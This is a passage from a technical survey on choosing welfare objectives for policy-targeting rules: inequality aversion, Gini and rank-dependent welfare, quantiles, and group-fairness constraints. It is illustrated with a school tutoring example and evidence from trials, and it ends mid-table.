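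Minimising the total shortfall works better. With a line at 50, tutoring cuts a group B student's shortfall from 10 points to 4. With a line at 75, it cuts the shortfall by 6 points for a group B student and 5 for a group A student. This rule gives group B priority for any line between 40 and 76, and group A priority for any line above 76. Once the line reaches 80, everyone is at or below it even with tutoring, so minimising the shortfall is the same as maximising the mean.

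*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) applies both objectives to cash transfers, using household surveys from 34 countries with 76% of the world's extremely poor people. Governments do not know what most households consume, so the transfers are based on predictors of consumption, such as housing materials. Minimising the number of people below $2.15 a day favours households just under that line, whereas minimising the total gap below it gives poorer households at least as much as others. An extra dollar reduces the gap only if the household receiving it is still poor, so each dollar goes to the household most likely to still be poor.

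In these data, the rules that minimised the poverty gap were at least as cheap as the rules designed to minimise the poverty rate, even for cutting the rate. That would be impossible with perfect knowledge, so the cause must be how the rules were learned. Minimising the rate requires estimating how many households are close to the poverty line, and the method for this could use fewer predictors. The gap-minimising rules also raised average log consumption by only 1% less than rules designed to maximise it. The poverty line remains arbitrary, and replacing it with the newer line of $3.00 in 2021 prices raises the cost by 64%.

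### When the effects are uncertain

A planner who knows the effects will choose the same policy whether they maximise E[u(Y)] or its egalitarian equivalent, since one rises whenever the other does. Zambrano shows that the choice of objective matters under uncertainty. Consider two policies for three people, with a two-thirds chance of good conditions and a one-third chance of bad ones. The cautious policy gives incomes of 4, 6 and 5 in good conditions and 2 each in bad ones. The bold policy gives 3, 8 and 10 in good conditions and 1 each in bad ones. If the planner averages the logarithm of income over people and conditions, the cautious policy scores higher, at 1.29 to 1.22. If the planner instead averages the egalitarian equivalents of the two conditions, the bold policy scores higher, at 4.48 to 3.95.

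Averaging logarithms builds in aversion to risk as well as to inequality, even if the planner is willing to take risks with a society in which everyone is equal. Zambrano therefore recommends averaging egalitarian equivalents instead. However, their average over several conditions is not a sum over people, so an objective that was decomposable may no longer be.

Zambrano applies this to microcredit (small loans to poor households), using a statistical model fitted to trials in five countries. The table shows effects on consumption in dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, and the estimated probability that each effect is positive.

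| | Effect on the mean | Effect on the egalitarian equivalent (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | +13.82 (83%) | −3.11 (14%) |
| India | +3.00 (83%) | −1.20 (29%) |
| Mexico | +5.65 (98%) | −3.76 (3%) |
| Mongolia | +8.58 (88%) | −1.35 (35%) |
| Morocco | −2.57 (23%) | +2.55 (82%) |

The treatment's estimated effects on mean consumption and on the egalitarian equivalent have opposite signs in every country, because large changes among the biggest consumers drive the mean, while small changes among the smallest consumers drive the egalitarian equivalent. Both signs are reasonably certain only in Mexico. The model assumes that consumption follows a lognormal distribution, in which a single parameter sets the spread at both ends. A treatment that appears to widen the spread at the top therefore also appears to lower consumption at the bottom, so this assumption may explain some of the reversal.

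Inequality aversion can count for or against a programme. Job Corps trains disadvantaged young people in the United States. Researchers observe wages only for those who find work, so they can only put bounds on the programme's effect on wages. Zambrano calculates the share of applicants to admit that minimises worst-case regret. Raising inequality aversion from θ = 0 to θ = 2 lowers this share from 59% to 42% under one set of bounds, but raises it from 66% to 95% under a tighter set. Under the tightest bounds, the share is 100% at both values of θ.

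None of these applications uses personal characteristics. They help a planner decide whether to offer a programme and to how many people, but not to whom.

### A Medicaid waiting list

Ben-Michael (2025), in *Partial identification via conditional linear programs*, does consider how to choose among people. In 2008 Oregon drew names at random from a waiting list for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The data cover 13,009 people, 48% of whom the state selected. The outcome is the number of visits to an emergency department for problems that primary care could have treated, and a person's utility is ten minus that number. The objective is a *power law* equivalent to Atkinson's, with λ = 1 − θ.

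Ben-Michael looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret relative to an ideal rule that knows how each person would respond. The candidate rules used only the number of emergency visits before the lottery. At λ = 1, the mean objective, the best rule selects nobody, because access increased visits on average regardless of how many earlier visits a person had made. At lower values of λ, the rule gives people with more earlier visits a higher chance of selection, though the difference shrinks again as inequality aversion becomes stronger. The result at λ = 1 is not a case against insurance, since reducing these visits is not Medicaid's only goal, as Ben-Michael notes. Changing λ does not correct for an outcome measure that leaves out most of a programme's aims.

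Unusually, the objective transforms each person's expected utility before the draw, so a student with an even chance of scoring 40 or 46 would count as a student on 43. This gives credit for fair chances, but it requires knowing both of a person's potential outcomes, which nobody can observe together. When λ differs from 1, the data can therefore only bound the value of a rule that uses a lottery. If the rule accepts or refuses each person without a lottery, only one potential outcome enters the formula and this problem does not arise.

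Ben-Michael also estimated an upper bound on how much worse the actual lottery is than the ideal rule, and found that the bound falls as inequality aversion rises. The fall is hard to interpret because the units change with λ, which may account for at least part of it. For someone who would otherwise have no visits, one visit counts as a loss of 1 unit at λ = 1, 0.105 at λ = 0 and 0.011 at λ = −1. The zero point of the utility scale also affects how visits are weighted. At λ = 0, a second visit counts for 12% more than the first, but would have counted for 71% more had utility been three minus the number of visits.

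### Outcomes that are only yes or no

Many important outcomes take only two values. A patient survives or dies, and a student graduates or does not. If success is 1 and failure is 0, then

E[u(Y)] = u(0) + P(Y = 1) · [u(1) − u(0)]

The bracket is the same positive number for everyone, so the effect of treatment on u(Y) is a constant multiple of its effect on the chance of success. The ranking of people is therefore the same for every θ. In the Kenyan HIV trial, where success meant staying in care with a suppressed virus, a planner who transformed the outcome this way would pay the same people as one who maximised the success rate.

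The same limit applies to many objectives besides Atkinson's, including those that weight people by their rank. With a yes/no outcome, the share of successes fixes the whole distribution. Any objective that depends only on the distribution is therefore a function of that share, and if it rises with the share, it ranks rules exactly as the mean does. By this measure, everyone who fails is equally badly off and everyone whom treatment saves from failure gains the same amount, so giving priority to the worse off does not change the ranking.

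Zambrano notes that inequality aversion has no effect if the planner applies u directly to yes/no outcomes, and that egalitarian equivalents restore its effect when the success rate is uncertain. But the effect is to make the planner favour treatments with uncertain success rates. If u is the square root, the egalitarian equivalent is the square of the success rate, so a standard treatment that works half the time scores 0.25. A new one with an even chance of working 20% or 75% of the time scores 0.30, although its expected success rate is only 47.5%. This makes the planner more willing to try the new treatment but doesn't give needier patients higher priority.

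### Need weights and predicted chances

When outcomes are yes or no, the planner can favour the worse off only by using information that the outcome leaves out. One way is to give each type of person a weight w(X), based on need or group, and maximise E[w(X) · Y]. People are then ranked by w(X) · τ(X), so the problem stays decomposable. Suppose the school records only passes, and tutoring raises the chance of passing from 70% to 80% in group A and from 40% to 46% in group B. Putting group A first gives 63 expected passes, compared with 61.4 for putting group B first. Group B comes first if its weight is more than five-thirds of group A's. Somebody has to choose that weight openly, as happens in some official guidance.

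Ranking people by need ignores how much treatment helps them, unlike weighting benefits by need. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) used five randomised trials to test how large need weights must be before ranking by need gives a better result than ranking by estimated effect. The treatments ranged from grants for very poor families in India to small classes in Tennessee. To represent a planner who could predict effects well, Sharma and Wilder ranked people using estimates that drew on those people's own recorded outcomes. This ranking beat ranking by need in most cases. Where some weighting reversed the result, it usually had to count a benefit to a person at the 75th percentile of need at least 4.5 times as much as the same benefit to a person at the 25th.

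No real rule could use those outcomes, and a ranking based on them partly reflects chance, so the 4.5 describes an ideal. When Sharma and Wilder predicted effects from recorded characteristics alone, ranking by need did at least as well as ranking by effect in two of the five trials, even with no extra weight on the worse off. The case for ranking by effect therefore depends on how good the predictions are. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) predicted both need and effect for a cash programme in Kenya, and found that choosing recipients by deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner's preferences were "extremely redistributive".

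The other way is to transform each person's predicted chance of success instead of the result. *Locally Robust Policy Learning* (Terschuur, 2025) studies objectives of the form E[u(γ(X))], where γ(X) is the average outcome among people with the same circumstances, such as parental income. The objective penalises only the inequality that these circumstances predict, which economists call inequality of opportunity. For the pass rates above, the calculation is the same as for the scores, and the places again switch to group B at a θ of about 0.92.

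For small gains, transforming the chance amounts to weighting each gain by γ^(−θ), where γ is the chance without treatment. One parameter then sets every weight, which is convenient and leaves less room for special pleading. But the weight depends only on the predicted outcome, so if two patients have the same chance of recovery and one is homeless, only explicit weights can favour the homeless patient.

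A planner can also combine fixed weights with a curve, but a strong enough curve overrides the weights. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a paper on whose preferences to collect when aligning AI systems, proves this for an objective that raises each person's utility to a power. If only one allocation is best for the worst off, any set of positive weights leads to that allocation when inequality aversion is high enough. In the school example, the curve alone favours a place in group B by 3.19 to 1 at θ = 3, so group B still takes priority when places in group A have triple weight.

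Transformed chances also depend on how well the planner can predict outcomes. If the recorded circumstances predict nothing, everyone has the same γ, and maximising u(γ) is the same as maximising the mean. The same is true if they predict a yes/no outcome perfectly, because every γ is then 0 or 1. The transformation can therefore give priority to the worse off only when prediction is informative but imperfect. With a better model, the planner might find that some group B students have a 60% chance of passing without tutoring and others a 20% chance, and their places in the queue would change even though the students had not. Need weights based on predicted risk share this problem, but weights based on income or housing do not.

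## What if the objective depends on everyone's outcomes at once?

The objectives in the last section score each person separately and add up the scores. A six-point gain for a student on 40 therefore has the same value whether the student's classmates are on 40 or 90. Prioritarians accept this, but telic egalitarians care how people compare with one another. *Rank-dependent* objectives take that comparison into account. They are weighted averages of people's outcomes, in which each person's weight depends on their rank from worst off to best off.

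### Weighting people by rank

The best-known example is the *Gini welfare function*. If a share τ of the population is worse off than someone, that person's outcome gets a weight of 2(1 − τ). The weight is 2 for the worst off, 1 in the middle and 0 at the top. The result equals

W = mean × (1 − Gini index)

where the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same.

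More simply, Gini welfare is the average, over many random picks of two students (possibly the same one twice), of the lower of their scores. When the school gives all 50 places to group A, which maximises the mean, the mean is 63.0 and Gini welfare is 53.3. When group B comes first, the mean falls to 61.4 but Gini welfare rises to 54.7. A school that maximised Gini welfare would therefore serve group B first.

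Picking more than two students puts more weight on the worst off. Kitagawa and Tetenov use a family of objectives with a parameter k:

W_k = ∫ (1 − F(y))^(k−1) dy

Here F(y) is the share of people whose outcome is y or less, and the integral runs from zero to infinity. The integrand is the chance that k − 1 people picked at random all have outcomes above y, so W_k is the average of the lowest outcome among them. W_k is the mean at k = 2, Gini welfare at k = 3, and the average lowest outcome among five people at k = 6. As k grows, the objective approaches maximin.

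For any k above 2, these objectives satisfy the *Pigou–Dalton principle*, under which moving income from a higher-ranked person to a lower-ranked one is an improvement as long as their ranks stay the same. Atkinson's family satisfies it too.

Rank weights have a practical advantage over the logarithm when the outcome is a test score. They average to one, so adding 100 to every score adds 100 to the Gini welfare of every rule, and the order of the rules stays the same. With the logarithm, the same change moved the places from group B back to group A. (Neither approach helps when the outcome is only yes or no, for the reason given in the last section.)

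### Why groups can't be treated separately

A person's weight depends on their rank, and their rank depends on how the school treats everyone else. The objective is therefore not decomposable, even when there are enough places for everyone.

Imagine another school with unlimited places and two groups of equal size, C and D. Everyone in group C scores 50. An intensive course would raise half of them to 70 and lower the other half to 40. Everyone in group D scores 30 without tutoring and 80 with it.

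If group D goes without tutoring, group C makes up the top half of the school. The students who gain from the course would be in the top quarter, where the average weight is 0.25, and those who lose would be in the next quarter, where it is 0.75. The weighted gain of 20 × 0.25 = 5 is smaller than the weighted loss of 10 × 0.75 = 7.5, so the school should not offer the course. If group D does get tutoring, group C makes up the bottom half. The weights are then 1.25 and 1.75, so the weighted gain is 25, the weighted loss is 17.5, and the school should offer the course. The course has the same effects on students' outcomes in both cases. If the school were maximizing the mean outcome, or the mean of any transformed outcome, group D's tutoring would not affect the decision about group C.

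Kitagawa and Tetenov give a similar example with incomes, in which treatment leaves each group's median unchanged but alters the spread. For some patterns of response, a small change in how one group responds makes the planner switch from treating only the first group to treating only the second. They also show that this complication disappears if treatment improves the whole distribution of outcomes for every type it affects and there is no budget constraint, because maximising Gini welfare then leads to the same rule as maximising the mean.

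With a budget, the interaction also makes the best rule harder to find. Suppose the first school starts with all 50 places in group A and moves them to group B one at a time. The first move takes 10 points from a group A student with a weight of about 1 and gives 6 points to a group B student with a weight of about 1.2, so Gini welfare falls. Welfare keeps falling until group B has nine places, and does not pass its starting level until group B has 18. The weight on the group B student rises with each move, reaching almost 2 for the last one to get a place, who was by then alone at the bottom. A planner who accepted only single moves that raised welfare would never leave the mean-maximising rule. Kitagawa and Tetenov describe efficient computation as an open question.

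### Learning the rule from a trial

An analyst can calculate the mean by adding up each trial participant's contribution, but calculating Gini welfare requires the whole distribution of outcomes that a rule would produce. Kitagawa and Tetenov estimate that distribution for each candidate rule from the participants whose random assignment matched the rule, weighting each participant by one over the chance of that assignment. They then apply the welfare formula to each estimated distribution and choose the rule with the highest estimated welfare.

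They prove that worst-case regret is at most

C · w₀ · (Υ/κ) · √(v/n)

The constant C, the minimum chance of treatment κ, the complexity v and the sample size n play the same roles as in their bound for the mean. Υ limits how often very large outcomes can occur, which matters for earnings, and w₀ is the weight on the lowest rank. Regret shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it does for the mean, and no method can improve on that rate. Opocher cautions that such guarantees apply to the procedure, averaged over possible samples, not to the rule that a particular trial produces.

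The weight w₀ is 1 for the mean, 2 for Gini welfare and k − 1 in general. At k = 6, w₀ is 5, and matching the bound for the mean would take 25 times as many participants. This is a worst case, but it suggests that more concern for the worst off requires more data.

Maximin for individuals is the extreme case. It chooses the rule d that maximizes min Y(d), the lowest outcome anyone in the population would have. This puts all the weight on a single rank, so w₀ is infinite and the bound is useless. Kitagawa and Tetenov exclude such objectives by requiring w₀ to be finite. The difficulty is real, because the person with the lowest outcome in a population may be unlike anyone in the trial.

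### Why lotteries don't help

Kitagawa and Tetenov also prove that a planner with one of these objectives never needs a lottery when there is no limit on places. For any rule that randomises, another rule does at least as well while giving everyone with the same recorded characteristics the same treatment.

The proof expresses a randomised rule as a mixture of deterministic rules. Suppose a rule gives each type of person some chance of treatment. We can draw one number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and treat every type whose chance is at least u. Each value of u gives a deterministic rule, and averaging the outcome distributions of these rules over u gives the original rule's distribution. Because welfare is convex in the outcome distribution, the original rule's welfare is at most the average welfare of the deterministic rules. So at least one of them must match or beat the original.

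The reason is that a lottery among identical people makes them unequal. In a class of only group B students, Gini welfare is 40 if nobody gets tutoring and 46 if everybody does. If a lottery gives tutoring to half of them, Gini welfare is 41.5, below the halfway point of 43.

The theorem may fail when places are limited, as it does in the school. With 50 places, the only non-randomised choices are to tutor nobody or to tutor all of group B, since group A has 60 members. Tutoring only group B leaves ten places empty and gives a Gini welfare of 54.6. Filling those places by lottery from group A raises it to 54.7.

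Even then, the lottery is only a way to fill the places. The formula assigns no value to the fair chance that Diamond and Broome thought mattered.

Under maximin over group averages, however, randomising can help even with unlimited places. Suppose a school has two equally large groups and may not use group membership in its rule. One programme would bring everyone in the first group to 60 and everyone in the second to 40, and another would do the reverse. If the school gives all its students the same programme, one group averages 40. If it assigns the programmes by lot, both groups average 50. Gini welfare is 45 either way, because half the students end up on 60 and half on 40.

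### The job-training trial again

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied their method to the US job-training study they had used for the mean objective, this time with 9,223 adults. The rules again use only education and earnings in the year before the programme. The table gives results for rules with one threshold for education and one for earnings. The Gini columns show *representative income*, the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. All amounts cover 30 months, before subtracting the cost of training.

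| Rule | Share treated | Average earnings | Gini (k = 3) | Extended Gini (k = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | 0% | $15,311 | $6,769 | $1,561 |
| Everybody treated | 100% | $16,487 | $7,423 | $1,786 |
| Maximise the mean | 95% | $16,646 | $7,490 | $1,807 |
| Maximise Gini welfare | 80% | $16,462 | $7,522 | $1,828 |
| Maximise k = 6 | 52% | $16,153 | $7,388 | $1,835 |

Maximizing Gini welfare instead of the mean lowers average earnings by $184 and raises representative income by $32. The rule for k = 6 treats only about half the applicants, mostly those with the lowest previous earnings.

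There is no budget limit here, so the withheld places do not go to anyone else. The rule that maximises Gini welfare leaves 20% of people untrained because training them appears to raise the top of the earnings distribution and lower other parts of it. This rule gives higher earnings than the mean-maximising rule between roughly the 40th and 80th percentiles, and lower earnings above that. The gains are therefore mainly in the middle of the distribution, even though the objective puts the most weight on the bottom.

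These differences are small, and Kitagawa and Tetenov report them without confidence intervals. Each rule's score on its own objective is also likely to be too high, because they chose each rule because it scored highest on that objective in the same data.

The shape of the rule seems to matter at least as much as the objective. Kitagawa and Tetenov also tried rules that divide people with one straight line through education and earnings. The straight-line rule that maximises the mean has a representative income of $7,528 under Gini welfare, slightly above the $7,522 of the threshold rule designed to maximise Gini welfare, and its average earnings are $208 higher. Ye (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning*, reanalysed the trial under the mean objective and found strong evidence that decision trees, which split people repeatedly on one characteristic at a time, do better than straight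 lines. An agency that wants to help low earners might do better to look for a better class of rules before debating k.

The results also depend on whom the planner ranks. Everyone in the study was economically disadvantaged, so the person ranked highest, who gets a weight of zero, may still be poor by national standards. If all the participants were in the poorest tenth of the country, ranking them nationally would give them weights between 1.8 and 2, and the best rule would hardly differ from the one that maximises the mean. Kitagawa and Tetenov show how to extend the method to a wider population whose distribution is known.

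Gini welfare also depends on who pays for the programme, whereas the mean depends only on the total cost. If everyone pays an equal share, Gini welfare falls by exactly the cost per person. But if recipients pay for their own training, a $1,000 course for someone near the bottom counts as a loss of almost $2,000.

### Looking only at the worst-off fraction

Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, propose a simpler objective, the average outcome of the worst-off fraction α of the population. At α = 1 it is the mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches maximin. It gives equal weight to everyone in the fraction and none to anyone else. In the school, group B comes first for any fraction below 74%.

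A transfer from someone better off to someone worse off therefore raises the objective only if it crosses the cutoff. With α = 0.25, moving points from a student at the 60th percentile to one at the 10th raises the objective, but moving them from the 20th percentile to the 5th does not change it. Both transfers raise Gini welfare, because it is a weighted average, over every possible α, of the average outcome among the worst-off fraction α.

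In return, the problem becomes nearly decomposable. Fan and colleagues use the fact that the worst-off average equals

max over η of { η + (1/α) · E[min(Y − η, 0)] }

where the best η is the outcome level that separates the worst-off fraction from everyone else. Once η is fixed, what remains is to minimise the average shortfall below it, as with a poverty line. Each type should then get treatment if that reduces its own average shortfall. The types affect one another only through η, much as types that share a budget affect one another only through its cutoff.

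This objective is also useful for a reason unrelated to justice. The average outcome of the worst-off quarter is the lowest average that any group making up at least a quarter of the population could have. A rule that keeps this average high therefore offers some protection if the programme later serves a different mix of people than the trial did.

Fan and colleagues used straight-line rules to analyse the same 9,223 people. Their estimates of the same quantities differ slightly from Kitagawa and Tetenov's because they use a different estimation method.

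| Rule | Average of the worst-off quarter | Average of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | $377 | $15,241 |
| Treat everyone | $451 | $16,520 |
| Maximise the worst-off quarter | $531 | $15,773 |
| Maximise the worst-off half | $495 | $16,266 |
| Maximise the mean | $453 | $16,673 |

The rule that maximises the overall average leaves the worst-off quarter 14.6% below the best average it could have, while the rule that maximises the worst-off quarter's average lowers the overall average by only 5.4%. Fan and colleagues conclude that policy makers who want more equality should choose a rule that targets a small fraction of the worst-off, such as the bottom 25% or 30%.

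The percentages make this trade look better than it is. In dollars, the worst-off quarter gains $78 a head over 30 months, while average earnings across the whole population fall by $900, well over half of what the programme adds. Average earnings in the upper three-quarters fall by about $1,200. A planner could still accept the trade if $78 helps the people at the bottom a great deal. But someone who earns $453 in 30 months presumably lives mostly on something else, so earnings may not be a good guide to who is worst off.

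The estimates are also imprecise. When Fan and colleagues allow for several rules tying for best, the 95% interval for the highest attainable average in the worst-off quarter runs from $146 to $915, which includes the $451 from treating everyone. Estimates become less precise as the fraction shrinks because they use less of the sample. Estimating the average of the worst-off quarter, for example, uses only about a quarter of it.

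They suggest a safeguard for everyone above the cutoff but leave it to future work. The planner would consider only rules whose outcome distribution is at least as good, at every level, as the distribution without the programme.

### Quantiles, medians and floors

Another option is to maximise one quantile of the outcome distribution, such as the 25th percentile. Xia, Zhang and Kong (2025), in *A sequential classification learning for estimating quantile optimal treatment regimes*, turn this problem into a series of classification tasks that standard machine-learning methods can handle. They describe a low quantile as a fairer target than the mean because it focuses on people who would otherwise do relatively badly.

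The school example shows how little protection this can give. The table applies the objectives to three ways of filling the 50 places. In the lottery, 30 places go to group A and 20 to group B.

| Objective | Group A first | Lottery over the whole school | Group B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 63.0 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| Gini welfare (k = 3) | 53.3 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Extended Gini (k = 6) | 42.6 | 43.9 | 47.9 |
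| Average of the worst-off quarter | 40.0 | 41.2 | 46.0 |
| 25th percentile | 40 | 46 | 46 |
| Median | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The 25th percentile reaches 46 as soon as fewer than 25 students still score 40. Tutoring 16 students from group B is enough, so the objective gives the school no reason to tutor the other 24. Fan and colleagues make the same criticism, that a quantile ignores how people below it fare. Taking points from the student at the bottom and giving them to the student at the 25th percentile can even raise that percentile. The median doesn't help either, because it falls among untutored group A students in all three cases.

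Cui and Han (2024), in *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, object that the rule that maximises a quantile of everyone's outcomes has no simple formula, and that whether one group is treated can depend on treatment effects in another. *Median Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Leqi and Kennedy, 2021) calls the absence of such dependence "across-group fairness" and achieves it by taking the median within each group. A group is treated if its own median outcome is higher with treatment than without.

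The dependence is not obviously unfair. Gini welfare has it too, and anyone who thinks relative position matters should expect one group's treatment to depend on how others are doing. Medians within types avoid the dependence by giving up comparisons between types. They protect the typical member of each type from a rule driven by a few extreme results, but they give no priority to worse-off types and are unaffected by transfers away from the middle. In the school, where everyone in a group gains the same amount, they again put group A first.

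Cui and Han see another problem with medians within types. The person in the middle with treatment may not be the person in the middle without it, so a higher median does not mean that most people gained. They prefer to use a quantile of the individual gains, Y(1) − Y(0). Suppose that treatment raises 20 people in every 100 by 50 points and lowers the other 80 by 5. The mean gain is 6 points and the median gain is −5, so a planner who maximises the mean treats everyone, while one who uses the median treats nobody, as a majority vote would require. A planner who uses a lower quantile is more cautious and treats people only if nearly everyone benefits.

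This objective protects people from harm from the treatment itself, which none of the other objectives does directly. But it ignores how well off anyone is, so it gives no weight to transfers to the worse off. The quantile also depends on both of a person's potential outcomes, only one of which is observed, so Cui and Han can usually only put bounds on it. They then choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret within those bounds.

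The last approach keeps the mean as the objective and adds a floor for the worst off. Fan and colleagues cite Fang and co-authors (2023) among those who maximise the mean subject to a fairness constraint, and *Efficient and Robust Transfer Learning of Optimal Individualized Treatment Regimes* describes criteria that guarantee lower-tail results above a preset threshold. A floor is easy to explain, and it does not reduce the mean if the mean-maximising rule already meets it. But once the floor is met, further transfers to the worse off have no value under this objective.

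How much a floor protects the worst-off students depends on which statistic it applies to. If the school requires a 25th percentile of at least 45, the best rule tutors 16 students from group B and 34 from group A, for a mean of 62.4. If the school instead requires the worst-off quarter to average at least 45, it has to tutor 36 students from group B, and the mean falls to 61.6.

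## What if fairness between groups is a constraint?

A planner concerned about groups can keep the mean as the objective but require the rule to treat different groups equally in some respect, just as a planner can add a floor for the worst off. Computer scientists who work on fairness commonly do this. The planner doesn't have to choose an inequality parameter, and an auditor with access to the records can check whether the rule meets the requirement.

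The planner still has to decide what should be equal. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) distinguishes action fairness, which concerns who gets the treatment, from value fairness, which concerns the resulting outcomes. Outcomes can mean either gains or final scores. In the school example, these conditions lead to different rules. If a rule assigns a fraction of a place, a lottery decides who gets it.

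| Condition | Places, A / B | Average gain, A / B | Average final score, A / B | School mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 0 | 8.3 / 0 | 78.3 / 40.0 | 63.0 |
| Equal treatment rates | 30 / 20 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 75.0 / 43.0 | 62.2 |
| Equal average gains | 23.7 / 26.3 | 3.9 / 3.9 | 73.9 / 43.9 | 61.9 |
| Smallest gap in final scores | 0 / 40 | 0 / 6.0 | 70.0 / 46.0 | 60.4 |

A school can equalise treatment rates without any data on outcomes, but group A then gains more. Equalising gains leaves the original 30-point gap unchanged, which is acceptable to someone who holds the school responsible only for what it adds. Someone who thinks the gap itself is unjust will compare final scores instead. No allocation can equalise those, because group B reaches only 46 with tutoring and group A has 70 without it.

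Worse-off groups sometimes gain less in practice. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) studies scrubbers, which remove pollutants from power-plant exhaust. It finds that 99% of installations are protective but that a high-poverty group benefits less than a low-poverty group.

### A separate cutoff for each group

Without a fairness condition, everyone faces the same cutoff. To see what equal treatment rates change, let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of the population. The school maximises E[d(X) · τ(X)] subject to two conditions: it cannot exceed its places, and E[d | A] must equal E[d | B]. The method of Lagrange multipliers puts a price on each condition, c for a place and λ for a difference in treatment rates. The school then maximises

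E[d · τ] − c · E[d] − λ · (E[d | A] − E[d | B])

Treating one more person raises a small group's treatment rate by more than a large group's, so λ enters divided by the group's share. The best rule treats

- a member of group A if τ(X) > c + λ/p_A
- a member of group B if τ(X) > c − λ/p_B

Each group gets its own cutoff. In the school, both groups have some members with places and some without, so each group's effect must equal its cutoff: 10 = c + λ/0.6 and 6 = c − λ/0.4. This gives c = 8.4 and λ = 0.96. One extra place, split 60:40 between the groups to preserve parity, would add 8.4 points. Letting group A's treatment rate exceed group B's by ten percentage points would raise the school's mean by about 0.1.

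If the constraint is equal average gains, the same steps with a multiplier μ put weights on the gains. The rule treats a member of group A if (1 − μ/p_A) · τ(X) > c and a member of group B if (1 + μ/p_B) · τ(X) > c. In the school, the weights are 0.79 for group A and 1.32 for group B. Their ratio is five-thirds, the need weight at which a place is worth the same in either group. A parity condition therefore contains a need weight that nobody has to state or defend.

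In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved a similar result for courts deciding whom to detain before trial. A court that weighs the violent crimes it prevents against the cost of detention should detain everyone above a single level of risk. If it must also detain equal shares of each racial group, the best rule has a different cutoff for each group. On a ten-point risk scale, it might detain white defendants who score above 4 and black defendants only if they score above 6. The best rule also has different cutoffs if the court must detain equal shares of the defendants in each group who would not have committed a violent crime.

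Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that the single cutoff satisfies one important idea of equality, that everyone faces the same standard. Requiring parity between groups means giving up that common standard. With the school's cutoffs of 10 for group A and 6 for group B, a group A student who would gain 9 points would miss out, while a group B student who would gain 7 would get a place.

### Taking from one group without giving to the other

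Suppose the school maximises the mean but limits the gap in final scores. As it lowers the limit, it moves places from group A to group B until all 40 group B students have one and the gap is 25.7 points. From there the school can narrow the gap only by leaving places empty. Each place it withdraws from group A narrows the gap by a sixth of a point and lowers the mean by a tenth of a point. At a gap of 24 points, ten places are empty and the mean is 60.4.

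This is levelling down, and the school has reached it by optimising correctly. The rule is *Pareto-dominated*, since filling the ten places would help group A without making anyone in group B worse off. When places start to go empty, the weight on group A's gains, 1 − μ/p_A, has fallen to zero. If the limit could go lower, the weight would turn negative and the rule would give places to any group A students whom tutoring harmed.

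Equal treatment rates can also hurt the group they are meant to protect. Suppose tutoring helped each group A student by 10 points and harmed each group B student by 1, and there were places for everyone. The mean-maximising rule would tutor only group A. If the rates had to be equal, it would tutor everyone, because group A's gains outweigh group B's losses. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, likewise reports cases in which supposedly fair constraints made some subgroups significantly worse off.

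In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) consider an organisation that accepts or rejects people, whose interests may differ from its own, according to p, their predicted chance of success. They prove that every rule with the best available trade-off between the organisation's utility and a measure of fairness between groups uses a cutoff on p for each group. For some groups, however, the rule may accept the people below the cutoff and reject those above it.

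Their example shows how this happens. The organisation gains 1 from accepting someone who succeeds and loses 0.5 from accepting someone who fails, so on its own it would accept anyone with p above one-third. A decision subject gains 1 from acceptance if they succeed and loses 1 if they fail. Wilms and Heitz compare this to a treatment that can save sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones, with p as the chance of being sick. If fairness puts a weight w on a group's benefits, the rule accepts a member when

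(1.5p − 0.5) + w · (2p − 1) > 0

If w is −2, this simplifies to p < 0.6. The organisation then treats the patients who are probably healthy and turns away those most likely to need the drug.

When the aim is to shrink a gap between groups, benefits to the group that is ahead get a negative weight. In Wilms and Heitz's simulated population, such rules were optimal whenever the permitted gap was below 0.18, because they left the organisation better off than other ways of closing the gap. Wilms and Heitz call the result counterintuitive and connect it with earlier work on "cherry-picking". Such rules also level down, and more harshly than leaving places empty does.

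Accepting people with a low chance of success can be sensible. If a remedial class helps students who are likely to fail and wastes everyone else's time, a positive weight on students' benefits can produce the same kind of cutoff, and the rule then selects the students who need the class. For measures that compare whole groups' average benefits, Wilms and Heitz show that such cutoffs can arise only if acceptance helps people at some values of p and harms them at others, so tutoring that helps everyone would not produce them.

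### Efficiency first, then fairness

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, avoid levelling down by changing the order of the problem. They discard every dominated rule before they consider fairness:

1. Calculate each group's average gain under every permitted rule. Call these W_A and W_B.
2. Find the *Pareto frontier*, which contains the rules that no other permitted rule dominates. To trace it, maximise α · W_B + (1 − α) · W_A for every α between 0 and 1.
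3. Choose a measure of unfairness, such as the difference in treatment rates or in average gains.
4. Pick the rule on the frontier with the lowest unfairness.

Setting α to group B's population share would give the mean objective, but here the fairness measure determines α. Viviano and Bradic see this as an advantage because a planner would find it hard to justify particular group weights to the public.

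In the school, every rule on the frontier fills all 50 places. Treating nobody would equalise both treatment rates and gains, but it is not on the frontier. The table's equal-rates and equal-gains rules are on the frontier, so the method selects them unchanged. If the school wants the smallest gap in final scores, the method gives 40 places to group B and 10 to group A, for a mean of 61.4 instead of 60.4.

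Viviano and Bradic applied the method to an entrepreneurship programme for undergraduates in North America. The data cover 335 finalists, 26% of them women, and the rule could admit at most 150. The outcome was whether a student worked in the start-up after the programme ended. The table gives estimates for rules based on characteristics such as major, school rank and years to graduation. The last column weights women and men by their shares of the finalists.

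| Rule | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the mean, using gender | 37.6% | 27.2% | 30.0% |
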